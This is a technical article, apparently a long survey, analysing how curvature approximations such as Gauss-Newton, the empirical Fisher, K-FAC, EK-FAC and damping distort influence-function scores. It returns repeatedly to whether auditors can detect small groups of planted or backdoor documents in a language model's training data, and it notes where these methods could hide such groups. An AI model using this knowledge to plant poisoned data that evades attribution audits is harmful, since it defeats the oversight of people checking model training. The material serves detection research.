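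At a minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, but the individual errors can remain large. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) therefore warn, in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, that stationarity alone does not control the dropped term. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that, in practice, researchers compute influence at the parameters where training happened to stop. A low loss does not guarantee a small error either. For a class of regularised least-squares problems, Rhee and Byun (2026) prove in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* that the relative error of $G$ is below about 0.30 at every global minimum but at least 1.875 at another point in the same low-loss region, where the Hessian also has negative eigenvalues.

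$R$ is also close to zero when the outputs are nearly linear in the parameters, because their second derivatives are then small. Very wide networks can approach this regime with suitable initialisation and small learning rates, but a network that stays in it barely changes its internal features during training. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, argue that modern networks learn features, and that $R$ is the only part of the Hessian that contains second-order information about those features.

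In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so the within-layer blocks of $R$ are zero almost everywhere. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, show that the diagonal blocks of the Hessian therefore come entirely from $G$. The cross-layer blocks of $R$ remain, as in the two-weight example, because the output contains products of weights from different layers. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, overlooks these products in writing that the Hessian and $G$ coincide for ReLU networks.

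K-FAC discards cross-layer curvature anyway, so starting from $G$ loses nothing more for a ReLU network. For GPT-2, starting from $G$ also loses some curvature within layers. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU with a non-zero second derivative, which gives $R$ entries within layers too.

It is less clear how much the dropped term matters in practice. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier work in which $G$ closely tracked the full Hessian during training. But two matrices can agree closely in their large eigenvalues and still have quite different inverses. Geertsema and Geertsema tested the inverse directly by using it to predict how a network's outputs would shift if one training label changed slightly. Influence scores use the same inverse. They trained a network with about 41,000 parameters on 2,000 images of digits and compared the predictions with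 actual retraining. The predictions explained 92 percent of the variance in the shifts with the exact Hessian and 74 percent with $G$. On three tabular datasets, they explained at least 99 percent with the exact Hessian and between 93 and 96 percent with $G$.

Geertsema and Geertsema picked the training labels at random, so these figures describe typical examples rather than rare ones. The networks were also trained to near-stationarity, whereas Hong and colleagues found that this step loses the most accuracy early in training. A model may still be early in learning an example it has seen only once or twice, even when it has nearly finished learning everything else.

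### Unlearned and memorised examples

When a model chooses between two labels and gives the correct one probability $p$, the prediction error, which multiplies the network's second derivative in $R$, has size $1 - p$. The output curvature, which multiplies the squared slopes in $G$, is $p(1-p)$, so the error is $1/p$ times as large as the curvature.

| Probability of the correct label | Weight in the dropped term | Weight in Gauss-Newton | Ratio |
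|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 |

The Gauss-Newton weight is the same at a predicted probability of 0.01 as at 0.99. The output curvature does not depend on which label is correct, so swapping every label in the training set would not change $G$ if the parameters stayed fixed. A planted document whose answer the model gives a very low probability can therefore contribute as much to $G$ as one whose answer it has memorised.

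The ratio in the table is not yet a ratio of curvatures, because each weight multiplies a quantity that depends on the network. Let $a$ be the slope of the model's score for the correct label along some direction, and $b$ the second derivative of that score. The curvature of the loss on the example is then

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)\,a^2}_{\text{Gauss-Newton}} - \underbrace{(1-p)\,b}_{\text{dropped}} = (1-p)\,(p\,a^2 - b).$$

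If $a = 1$ and $b$ is a fairly mild −0.5, then at $p = 0.01$ the true curvature is about 0.50 and the Gauss-Newton value is 0.0099, about fifty times too small. If nothing else contributed curvature along this direction, the influence score would be about fifty times too large. With $b = 0.5$, the true curvature would be about −0.49, so the Gauss-Newton value would have the wrong sign. In a network that is linear along this direction, $b$ is zero and the Gauss-Newton value is exact.

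At the end of training, though, an unlearned example is unlikely to have a parameter direction that affects no other example. If it did, the optimiser could move along that direction and learn the example. When an example remains unlearned, either training stopped too early, or other data or regularisation hold the parameters in place. If other data do, they may contribute enough curvature to make the error in the example's own contribution unimportant.

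Both weights are tiny for a memorised example. If $a = 1$ and a corpus of a million documents contains 250 memorised ones, each with $p = 0.99$ on its decisive token, those 250 contribute a Gauss-Newton curvature of $0.00025 \times 0.0099$, or about 0.0000025. This is about a hundredth of the value in the previous section, which assumed a curvature of 1 per document. Because of this *saturation*, very little curvature is left for any later approximation to preserve.

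A good fit to the data also justifies Gauss-Newton less with cross-entropy than with squared error. With squared error, the output curvature stays at 1 as the error goes to zero, so the relative error in $G$ also goes to zero. With cross-entropy, $G$ and $R$ shrink together, and their ratio approaches $b/a^2$. At $p = 0.99$, a $b$ of 0.5 gives a true curvature of 0.0049, half the Gauss-Newton value, so the approximation would halve the score of a group with its own direction. With a $b$ of −0.5, the score would be about 1.5 times its true value. Whether the score is too small or too large depends on the network, and measuring how well the model fits the documents would not reveal which.

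### Drawing labels from the model

For the usual losses, $G$ equals the *Fisher information matrix*, which statisticians use to measure how precisely data can determine a model's parameters:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \text{model}}\left[\nabla L(x_i, \hat{y})\, \nabla L(x_i, \hat{y})^\top\right].$$

The labels $\hat{y}$ come from the model's own predictions rather than from the training data. Martens proves the equality for a family of losses that includes squared error and softmax cross-entropy, as long as the softmax is treated as part of the loss. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) relies on this equality for the token-level loss used to train language models.

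In the two-label case, the equality takes one line. The model draws the correct label with probability $p$, which gives a squared error of $(1-p)^2$, and the wrong one with probability $1-p$, which gives $p^2$. The average is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which is the output curvature. The residual term drops out because labels drawn from the model's own distribution produce an average prediction error of zero.

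The equality provides a way to estimate $G$ with little computation, by running the model on each input, drawing a label from its predictions, and computing an ordinary gradient. K-FAC's inventors draw a single label per input. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig describe this estimate as unbiased but noisy. For rare data the noise can be severe. At $p = 0.01$, 99 percent of the curvature comes from the correct label, which the model draws one time in a hundred, and at $p = 0.99$ the same is true of the wrong label.

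If an output has probability $s$, the chance that it comes up at least once in $n$ independent draws is $1 - (1-s)^n$. Suppose each of the 250 documents has one decisive token, and the same output is unlikely at all of them:

| Probability of the output | Chance in 250 draws (one per document) | Chance in 2,500 draws (ten per document) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 22% | 92% |
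| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 22% |

If the output has a probability of 0.001 and each document gets one draw, 78 percent of runs never produce the output. In the two-label case, the group's estimated curvature in those runs is about a thousandth of its correct value. If the output appears exactly once, the estimate is about four times too high. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but an auditor normally has only one. Because influence scores use the inverse of the curvature, the frequent underestimates produce very large scores unless damping limits them.

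The same applies to a backdoor that the model has learned thoroughly. If the planted response has a probability of 0.999, 250 draws will probably all return it. The sampled gradients are then nearly zero, and the group seems to contribute almost no curvature.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig point out that computing the expectation exactly from the output Jacobian avoids this noise, although common software supports this poorly. For a language model, that Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary. They also warn against taking the most likely label instead of sampling one, as some implementations do. This reduces the noise but introduces a bias, and it excludes unlikely outputs altogether.

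### The empirical Fisher

Since training already produces gradients for the true labels, it is tempting to use those instead. The result is the *empirical Fisher*:

$$\tilde{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla L(x_i, y_i)\, \nabla L(x_i, y_i)^\top.$$

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample-based estimate of the Fisher, because its labels do not come from the model. In the two-label case, its weight is $(1-p)^2$ instead of $p(1-p)$. This weight is 99 times too large at $p = 0.01$, correct at $p = 0.5$, and 99 times too small at $p = 0.99$.

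Martens illustrates the problem with a model whose output is its single parameter $\theta$ and whose target is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature and the Fisher are both 1 everywhere. The empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, so it is a hundredth of the true curvature at $\theta = 0.1$ and zero at the minimum.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue that a good fit brings the empirical Fisher close to the Fisher, as its defenders claim, only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has enough data, relative to its capacity, to find it. Large networks can fit individual training examples almost perfectly without learning that distribution. The gradients on those examples, and therefore the empirical Fisher, then go to zero, while the Hessian generally does not.

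Suppose a rare group has its own direction and contains $n$ similar examples, the query is another like them, $f$ is its loss, and $b$ is zero. The correct effect of removing one example is $(1-p)/(pn)$, as in the previous section. With the empirical Fisher, the factors of $(1-p)^2$ in the gradients and the curvature cancel, and the estimate is $1/n$ however well the model has learned the group. For 250 memorised examples with $p = 0.99$, this is 0.004 instead of 0.00004. The inflated score might help an auditor who only wants to find these examples, but it would greatly overstate the effect of deleting them. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig note that other programmers have re-implemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, so readers cannot tell from a method's name which matrix it uses.

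### Why practitioners use Gauss-Newton anyway

For these losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, but a network's Hessian may have many, and each one reverses the sign of the influence along its eigenvector. The influence formula assumes that the parameters are at a minimum, so a score that is negative because of this reversal does not mean that the example was harmful.

Rare groups are especially vulnerable to this. If 250 memorised documents contribute a curvature of 0.0000025 along their direction, a residual of −0.000003 from the rest of the corpus would reverse the sign of their influence. In $G$, no example can reduce the curvature that another contributes. Martens adds that this makes $G$ easier than the Hessian to estimate from a subset of the data. Bayesian methods that need a valid covariance matrix use $G$ for similar reasons.

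The Gauss-Newton approximation's success in optimisation is weaker evidence that it estimates influence well. *Error whitening* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found that Gauss-Newton trains models better than Newton's method, which uses the exact Hessian. The paper attributes this to something other than how accurately Gauss-Newton approximates the Hessian. A matrix can produce good training steps and still give a poor estimate of how the model would behave if it had been trained without a particular document.

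Dauphin and colleagues also found a training method for which the dropped term matters. Penalising large gradients raised accuracy in image classifiers with GELU activations and lowered it in those with ReLU, although the two had performed about equally well without the penalty. They could make the penalty more or less effective by changing only the second derivatives of the activations, and hence $R$.

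$G$ has no negative eigenvalues, but it may still not be invertible. In the two-weight example, its curvature along $(1, -1)$ is 0, so the influence formula would still divide by zero in that direction. Practitioners therefore add damping even after replacing the Hessian with $G$.

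## Kronecker-factored approximations: K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so its inverse is no easier to compute. K-FAC makes the inverse practical to compute by imposing a simple structure on the matrix. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed it to speed up training. According to the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), it is arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning, and researchers also use it in Laplace approximations, which estimate how uncertain a network's parameters are. The imposed structure can greatly inflate or shrink the influence of a rare group, depending on the rest of the data.

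### Dropping the curvature between layers

K-FAC starts by keeping only the curvature that links weights within the same layer. If $G_\ell$ is the part of the Gauss-Newton matrix that belongs to layer $\ell$, then

$$G \approx \mathrm{diag}(G_1, \dots, G_L), \qquad G^{-1} \approx \mathrm{diag}(G_1^{-1}, \dots, G_L^{-1}).$$

With $L$ layers of equal size, this cuts storage by a factor of $L$ and inversion time by a factor of $L^2$. It also splits each influence score into a sum of per-layer contributions, which shows where in the network the influence arises.

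Martens and Grosse justify ignoring links between layers by treating each entry of the gradient as a random variable. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scaling, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others. The best predictors of a gradient entry are probably other entries in the same layer, so the entries of the inverse that link different layers should be small. Martens and Grosse also tried a version that keeps the links between neighbouring layers. Hong and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the links between layers become relatively weaker as the number of output classes grows. This would make the approximation better suited to language models, which have large vocabularies. But that work covers only networks with at most one hidden layer, at random initialisation. In Hong and colleagues' own trained networks, the share of curvature between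 layers rose strongly with depth.

A rare group is a bad case for the prediction argument. Its documents produce gradients in many layers at once, so the part in one layer can predict the parts in the others exactly. Suppose the group makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, its documents all have the same gradient $g$ with a part $g_\ell$ in each layer, and no other data contribute curvature along any of these parts. For a query with the same gradient, the exact score is $1/\pi$. The block-diagonal score is

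$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\|g_\ell\|^4}{\pi \|g_\ell\|^4} \cdot \frac{1}{1} = \frac{L}{\pi}.$$

Each layer contributes the full $1/\pi$, as if it alone produced the group's behaviour. For the 250 documents in a million, the score in a 24-layer network would be 96,000 instead of 4,000.

The approximation makes the opposite error, underestimating the group's influence, if other data constrain each part separately and only the combination is unique to the group. If the two parameters of the valley from the introduction are in different layers, for example, the approximation deletes the off-diagonal entries of 49.5, leaving a curvature of 50.5 in every direction. With the exact curvature, example B, whose gradient points along the flat floor of the valley, scores 0.71, and example A, whose gradient points across the valley, scores 0.0071. With the approximation, both score 0.014.

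### Splitting a layer into two factors

The block for a single layer is still enormous. K-FAC shrinks it by using the form of a layer's gradient. If a weight connects input $j$ to output $i$, its gradient is the input activation $a_j$ times $\delta_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For the whole layer, the gradient is the Kronecker product $a \otimes \delta$, a list of all such products. The exact block is therefore

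$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top \otimes \delta \delta^\top\right],$$

where the average runs over the inputs and over labels drawn from the model. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$G_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^\top] = A \otimes S.$$

The product $A \otimes S$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole of $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so we only need to invert the two small factors. If $V$ is the query gradient reshaped to match the weights, applying the inverse to it gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

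The savings are large. In the smallest GPT-2, one weight matrix connects $M = 768$ inputs to $P = 3{,}072$ outputs and has about 2.4 million weights. Ignoring biases and constant factors, the figures for this matrix are:

| Curvature of one weight matrix | Numbers stored | Memory at four bytes each | Operations to invert or decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact block | $(MP)^2 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{12}$ | 22 terabytes | $(MP)^3 \approx 10^{19}$ |
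| K-FAC | $M^2 + P^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^7$ | 40 megabytes | $M^3 + P^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| EK-FAC | $M^2 + P^2 + MP \approx 1.2 \times 10^7$ | 50 megabytes | $M^3 + P^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$ |

Applying the inverse to a gradient then takes about $M^2P + MP^2$ operations, and the factors serve for every later query.

Averaging separately is correct if the products of activations are independent of the products of output gradients. Martens and Grosse call separate averaging "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a later proof that it is exact for deep linear networks. With squared error, labels drawn from the model differ from its predictions by noise that does not depend on the input, and a linear network passes this noise back through fixed weights, so the gradients are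 independent of the activations. In a ReLU network, the input determines which units are switched off, and those units pass no gradient back. With a softmax, the size of the gradient also depends on how confident the model is about that input.

Martens and Grosse derive the approximation error for any pair of weights. It consists of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure interactions among three or four variables beyond what their means and covariances capture. These cumulants are zero if activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. In a small digit classifier, K-FAC reproduced what they call the "coarse structure" of the exact matrix. But an activation that is zero on all but one input in 4,000 is far from Gaussian, and the coarse structure gives little information about the curvature there.

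### A rare joint event

Take a layer with two input features and two output gradients. A fraction $p$ of the inputs activates feature 2 and produces gradient 2. All the others activate feature 1 and produce gradient 1. Every activation and gradient has length 1. Both factors are then diagonal, with entries $1-p$ and $p$, and K-FAC multiplies them. For $p = 0.00025$, the share of the 250 documents, this gives:

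| Input feature | Output gradient | True curvature | K-FAC curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1-p = 0.99975$ | $(1-p)^2 = 0.9995$ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | $p(1-p) = 0.00025$ |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | $p(1-p) = 0.00025$ |
| 2 | 2 | $p = 0.00025$ | $p^2 = 0.0000000625$ |

K-FAC moves curvature from the combination that occurs to combinations that never do. Without damping, the group's score is $1/p^2$, or 16 million, instead of 4,000, and the predicted effect of removing one document is 16 instead of 0.004. K-FAC therefore overstates the rare influence by a factor of 4,000. An approximation that mixed the rare direction with its neighbours would have understated it.

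The size of the inflation depends on how closely the input and the gradient are tied together. If the input pattern occurs in a share $p_a$ of the data, the gradient pattern in a share $p_\delta$, and both together in a share $p_{a\delta}$, K-FAC overstates the influence by a factor of

$$\frac{p_{a\delta}}{p_a\, p_\delta}.$$

The factor falls from 4,000 to 100 if 1 percent of the data produce the group's gradient pattern, and to 10 if 10 percent do. K-FAC would therefore probably inflate the influence of a backdoor much more when its response is bizarre than when it is a common word, since ordinary text also produces gradients for common words.

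The error can reverse when the model has memorised the group. Suppose ordinary data produce the same gradient pattern with an average squared size of 0.25, but the model gives the planted response a probability of 0.99, so the group's average squared size is only 0.0099. K-FAC combines the group's rare activation with the gradient size of the ordinary data, so it overstates the curvature by a factor of about 25 and makes the group's score about 25 times too low.

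K-FAC inflates the scores of all rare coincidences, and the rarest ones most, so it can rank unrelated documents above the rare ones an auditor is looking for. Suppose the corpus also contains an unrelated document with an input and a gradient that occur nowhere else, and the query gradient has a small component of 0.001 along its direction. The document's true curvature is one in a million, so its correct score is $0.001/10^{-6} = 1{,}000$, below the group's 4,000. With K-FAC, the curvature is $10^{-12}$ and the score is a billion, about 60 times the group's K-FAC score of 16 million. If a corpus has many such documents, they could fill the top of the ranking.

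### Re-estimating the eigenvalues

The eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ are all the pairs of an eigenvector of $A$ with an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalues are the products of theirs. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, point out that these products need not match the curvature along the eigenvectors. Their method, EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors $u_k$ and measures the average squared gradient along each:

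$$s_k = \mathbb{E}\left[(u_k^\top g)^2\right].$$

In the joint-event example, K-FAC's eigenvectors are the four pairs in the table, which are also eigenvectors of the exact block. EK-FAC therefore measures exactly $p$ for the rare pair and zero for the pairs that never occur. The score returns to 4,000.

George and colleagues prove that, with these eigenvectors, no other eigenvalues bring the approximation closer to the exact matrix in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. But a small error in this norm can still accompany a large error in influence. In the joint-event example, K-FAC's error in this norm is about $2p$, or 0.05 percent of the exact matrix's norm, yet it inflates the rare influence 4,000 times. George and colleagues also note that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better inverse product.

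EK-FAC cannot correct the eigenvectors. To see what this does, let the rare input overlap with the common one, so that half its squared length lies on feature 1 and half on feature 2. It still produces gradient 2, which no other data produce, so the group keeps a direction of its own and its true score is still 4,000. The common input dominates $A$, so K-FAC's eigenvectors remain almost exactly the separate features. The group's gradient now splits evenly between two of them, and EK-FAC measures a curvature of $p/2$ along each. The score becomes

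$$\frac{1/2}{p/2} + \frac{1/2}{p/2} = \frac{2}{p} = 8{,}000,$$

twice the correct value. The two halves always occur together, but a matrix that is diagonal in these eigenvectors cannot represent that, so EK-FAC counts them as separate effects. A rare gradient spread over more eigenvectors that no other data used would be inflated further. K-FAC still gives about 16 million here. Without damping, the common input's score on itself doubles as well, through a direction with a curvature of about $10^{-8}$. Even slight damping removes that doubling, but not the group's.

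Wrong eigenvectors can also hide a rare group. Suppose half of the ordinary data activate feature 1 and produce gradient 1, while the other half activate both features equally, in the pattern $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and produce gradient 2. The rare group has the input pattern $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and also produces gradient 2. Among the data that produce gradient 2, only the rare group has this pattern, so its true curvature is 0.00025 and its true score is again 4,000.

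But $A$ pools the inputs of all the data, regardless of which gradient they produce. One of its eigenvectors lies at 22.5 degrees to feature 1 and the other is perpendicular to the first, so neither matches either input pattern. For gradient 2, EK-FAC measures curvatures of about 0.43 and 0.07 along these eigenvectors, nearly all from ordinary data. The group's score falls to about 12, which is over 300 times too low. More data would not correct the score, because the new eigenvalues are already correct for these eigenvectors.

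EK-FAC preserves the average influence of examples on themselves, at least when the exact block is invertible. An example's influence on itself is $g^\top G_\ell^{-1} g$, and the average over the gradients that define the block is the number of weights in the layer. EK-FAC gives the same average because each eigenvector contributes $s_k / s_k = 1$. So if EK-FAC overstates this score for some examples, it must understate it for others, a constraint that K-FAC does not have.

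Zhu and Cangelosi offer a bound on EK-FAC's error. If $v$ is the query gradient, $\lambda$ the damping constant, and $r^\star$ and $r$ the inverse products with the exact matrix and with EK-FAC, then

$$\|r^\star - r\| \le \|v\| \, \max_k \left|\frac{1}{t_k + \lambda} - \frac{1}{s_k + \lambda}\right|,$$

where $t_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvalue of the exact matrix and $s_k$ that of EK-FAC. The derivation assumes that the exact matrix has the same eigenvectors as EK-FAC. But in that case EK-FAC's eigenvalues are also correct, since the true eigenvalue along an eigenvector is the average squared gradient along it. With enough data, the bound is zero. It covers sampling noise and leaves out the error from wrong eigenvectors, so it gives no protection to the group that scored 12 instead of 4,000. Nor does it support Zhu and Cangelosi's conclusion that, for large models, EK-FAC has a much smaller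 error than an iterative solver.

Their experiments are more informative about typical data. They measured an LDS of between 0.43 and 0.50 for influence scores on four image datasets, averaged over 2,000 test images. They also ranked MNIST's handwritten digits by each image's influence on itself, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Such images are unusual, but they also tend to have large gradients, which can put them at the top of the ranking even if the curvature is wrong.

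### Measuring the cost of each step

Hong and colleagues used their small networks to measure how much accuracy each approximation loses. They trained on 1,617 images from a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks had 1, 4 or 8 layers with Tanh activations. Because Tanh is smooth, the curvature that Gauss-Newton drops is present within layers too. For each setting, they retrained 50 models on each of 100 random halves of the training data, or 5,000 models in total.

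The exact Hessian generally gave the best LDS, followed closely by Gauss-Newton, and then by Gauss-Newton without cross-layer curvature, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, in that order. The differences between methods shrank as training went on and were larger in deeper networks.

Hong and colleagues also measured how much each step contributes to the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. They describe the LDS figures as drops in percentage points, but the figures for each setting sum to 100, so they must be shares of the total drop in LDS. Each cell in the table gives the step's percentage share of the approximation error, then its percentage share of the LDS drop.

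| Network and training | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Dropping cross-layer curvature | Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | Kronecker eigenvalues (K-FAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
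| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the switch to Gauss-Newton accounts for 72 percent of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, it accounts for only 5 percent, and the largest share, 47 percent, comes from dropping the curvature between layers. The −2 means that EK-FAC did slightly better there than the exact blocks.

According to Hong and colleagues, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality. Their figures support this only for the error, and not in every setting. Across these five settings and three more that varied the network's width, the eigenvalues account for at most 46 percent of the LDS loss. In the wider networks, dropping cross-layer curvature accounted for 25 to 47 percent of it.

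The error measure may explain why the two columns of shares differ so much. It multiplies a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and compares the result with the original gradient. If the curvature along an eigenvector is $\lambda$ and the approximation has $\hat\lambda$, the relative error along that eigenvector is $\lambda/\hat\lambda - 1$, which the measure squares. Understating the curvature tenfold adds 81 to the error, but overstating it tenfold adds only 0.81. The measure is therefore very sensitive to the inflation that K-FAC can cause and barely sensitive to the suppression of a direction, although either could make an auditor miss a document.

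None of these results is broken down by how rare the data are. The digit classes are balanced, and removing a random half of the images mostly tests the combined influence of typical examples. The comparisons of Kronecker and exact eigenvectors also cover only the sharpest 20 percent of directions, whereas rare groups tend to depend on flat directions.

Hong and colleagues' eigenvalue cut-off of 0.0001 further limits the comparison. Suppose a few images share a direction that no others use, the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, and the slope of the score along the direction is 1. With the two-label weight of 0.0099, 16 such images would produce a curvature of $16 \times 0.0099 / 1{,}617$, just under the cut-off. The cut-off may therefore have removed from every method compared, including the exact Hessian, the directions of groups making up as much as 1 percent of the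 data. It also prevents extreme inflation, because any direction to which K-FAC assigns a curvature below 0.0001 gets a score of zero. The experiment shows that better curvature approximations improve attribution for small networks and ordinary data, but it leaves open whether the same steps matter most for rare data.

### EK-FAC in large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, in searches on four language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had to change the method for text because the gradient of a sequence is a sum over its tokens. If the gradients of all $T$ tokens point in the same direction, the curvature is $T$ times as large as it would be for independent tokens. Treating the tokens as independent could therefore understate the curvature by a factor of up to 512 for sequences of 512 tokens. Grosse and colleagues still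 computed the two Kronecker factors as if the tokens were independent, but estimated the eigenvalues from the full gradient of the sequence. This should help with documents that repeat one phrase many times, as planted documents might, but they note that it does not correct the eigenvectors.

They made two further simplifications to save computation and memory. For the largest model, they split each Kronecker factor into two blocks and ignored the correlations between them. When they tried this on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores for five queries changed only slightly. They also computed influence only for the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. This left out the attention layers, which let each token draw on the others. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored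 Parameterization* (2025), leaving out attention in a small language model reduced EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The drop could be larger for a backdoor, because the model needs attention to respond to a trigger earlier in the prompt.

Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues validated their scores by raising the weight of one training example in an already trained model and optimising again. They added penalties for moving the parameters or changing the outputs on other data. For a small change in the example's weight, the result should match an influence score computed with the exact Gauss-Newton matrix and the same damping. The test is therefore well suited to measuring the errors that K-FAC's structure introduces. On two regression datasets, three image datasets and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC agreed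 with this reference about as well as an iterative solver did, and took far less time when there were several queries. Both agreed with it better than a plain dot product of gradients did.

EK-FAC also did better than the dot product when Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 sequences for the origin of a statement about how inflation is measured. Under EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 sequences contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 under the dot product. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) reports that influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC also beat earlier attribution methods for image generators, both on LDS and in tests that retrained the model without the most influential images. Some of that gain may come from using the Gauss-Newton matrix, since the earlier methods in effect relied on the empirical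 Fisher.

These comparisons provide little evidence about rare groups. In the small-scale tests, Grosse and colleagues computed each correlation over 500 randomly chosen training examples. A sample of that size has an 88 percent chance of containing no member of a group whose share of the training data is 0.00025. Even if the sample did contain one, a large error in its score could easily have little effect on the correlation.

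The same uncertainty affects their conclusions about the models. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence they scanned scored above 1. A score of 1 would mean that adding a copy of the sequence raises the log-probability of the completion by 1. They inferred that the model had learned these responses from many sequences together, which is plausible for the ordinary facts and role-play they studied. But the scores would also be low if a small group of sequences was responsible for a response and EK-FAC shrank their scores. Low scores for a suspected backdoor would therefore not rule out a handful of planted documents.

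Grosse and colleagues also noticed that sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query. They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio of the $L^2$ norm to the $L^1$ norm of its token scores exceeded 2/3, and usually showed the top sequence below that threshold. They could not tell whether the marked sequences reflected errors in the method or real influence. Both inflated coincidences and a planted document whose effect comes from one decisive token would produce a high ratio. If $k$ tokens share the influence equally, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the filter removes any document whose influence rests on one or two tokens.

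## Damping, truncation, projection and sampling

K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature matrix practical to invert, but many of its eigenvalues are still close to zero, and dividing by them turns small errors into very large influence scores. Practitioners therefore add damping, discard the flattest directions or compress the gradients before inverting. They often also estimate the curvature from a sample of the training data to save computation. All of these steps can distort influence most along flat directions, which are the ones a rare group depends on.

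### How much influence damping removes

With a damping constant $\gamma$, the influence score becomes

$$\tau_\gamma = \sum_k \frac{q_k\, g_k}{\lambda_k + \gamma} = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \gamma} \cdot \frac{q_k\, g_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

The last fraction is the undamped contribution of direction $k$, so damping keeps a share $\lambda_k / (\lambda_k + \gamma)$ of it. The share is close to 1 where the curvature is far above $\gamma$, one half where the two are equal, and about $\lambda_k / \gamma$ where the curvature is far below. With a damping constant of 0.001, and with a curvature of 1 per document along each group's own direction (0.0099 for the memorised documents), the shares are:

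| Group | Average curvature | Influence kept |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the corpus | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 1 percent of the corpus | 0.01 | 91% |
| 250 documents in a million | 0.00025 | 20% |
| 250 memorised documents in a million | 0.0000025 | 0.25% |
| 250 documents in a billion | 0.00000025 | 0.025% |

The size of the corpus cancels out of the predicted effect of removing a document when the inverse is exact, but not when it is damped. If the gradients have length 1, no damped score can exceed $1/\gamma$, which is 1,000 here. The predicted effect of removing one of the 250 documents from the corpus of a billion is therefore about a millionth instead of 0.004.

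Damping shrinks all scores along a given direction by the same factor, so it does not reorder the documents within a rare group. But it can move the whole group below more common documents. For example, each of the 250 memorised documents has a gradient of length only 0.01 on the decisive token, and a query can have an equally small gradient there. The other tokens in the completion are ordinary and give the query a gradient of length 1 along a direction shared by a quarter of the corpus. Damping lowers a memorised document's score from about 40 to 0.1, while a document from that quarter still scores about 4.

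### When better factors stop helping

Heavy damping also erases most of the differences between curvature approximations. In the joint-event example of the previous section, a rare input always occurred together with a rare output gradient, and K-FAC inflated the group's score 4,000 times. Damping removes nearly all of that inflation:

| Documents in corpus | Method | Score without damping | Score with damping of 0.001 |
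|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Exact block or EK-FAC | 4,000 | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | K-FAC | 16,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | Exact block or EK-FAC | 4,000,000 | 999.8 |
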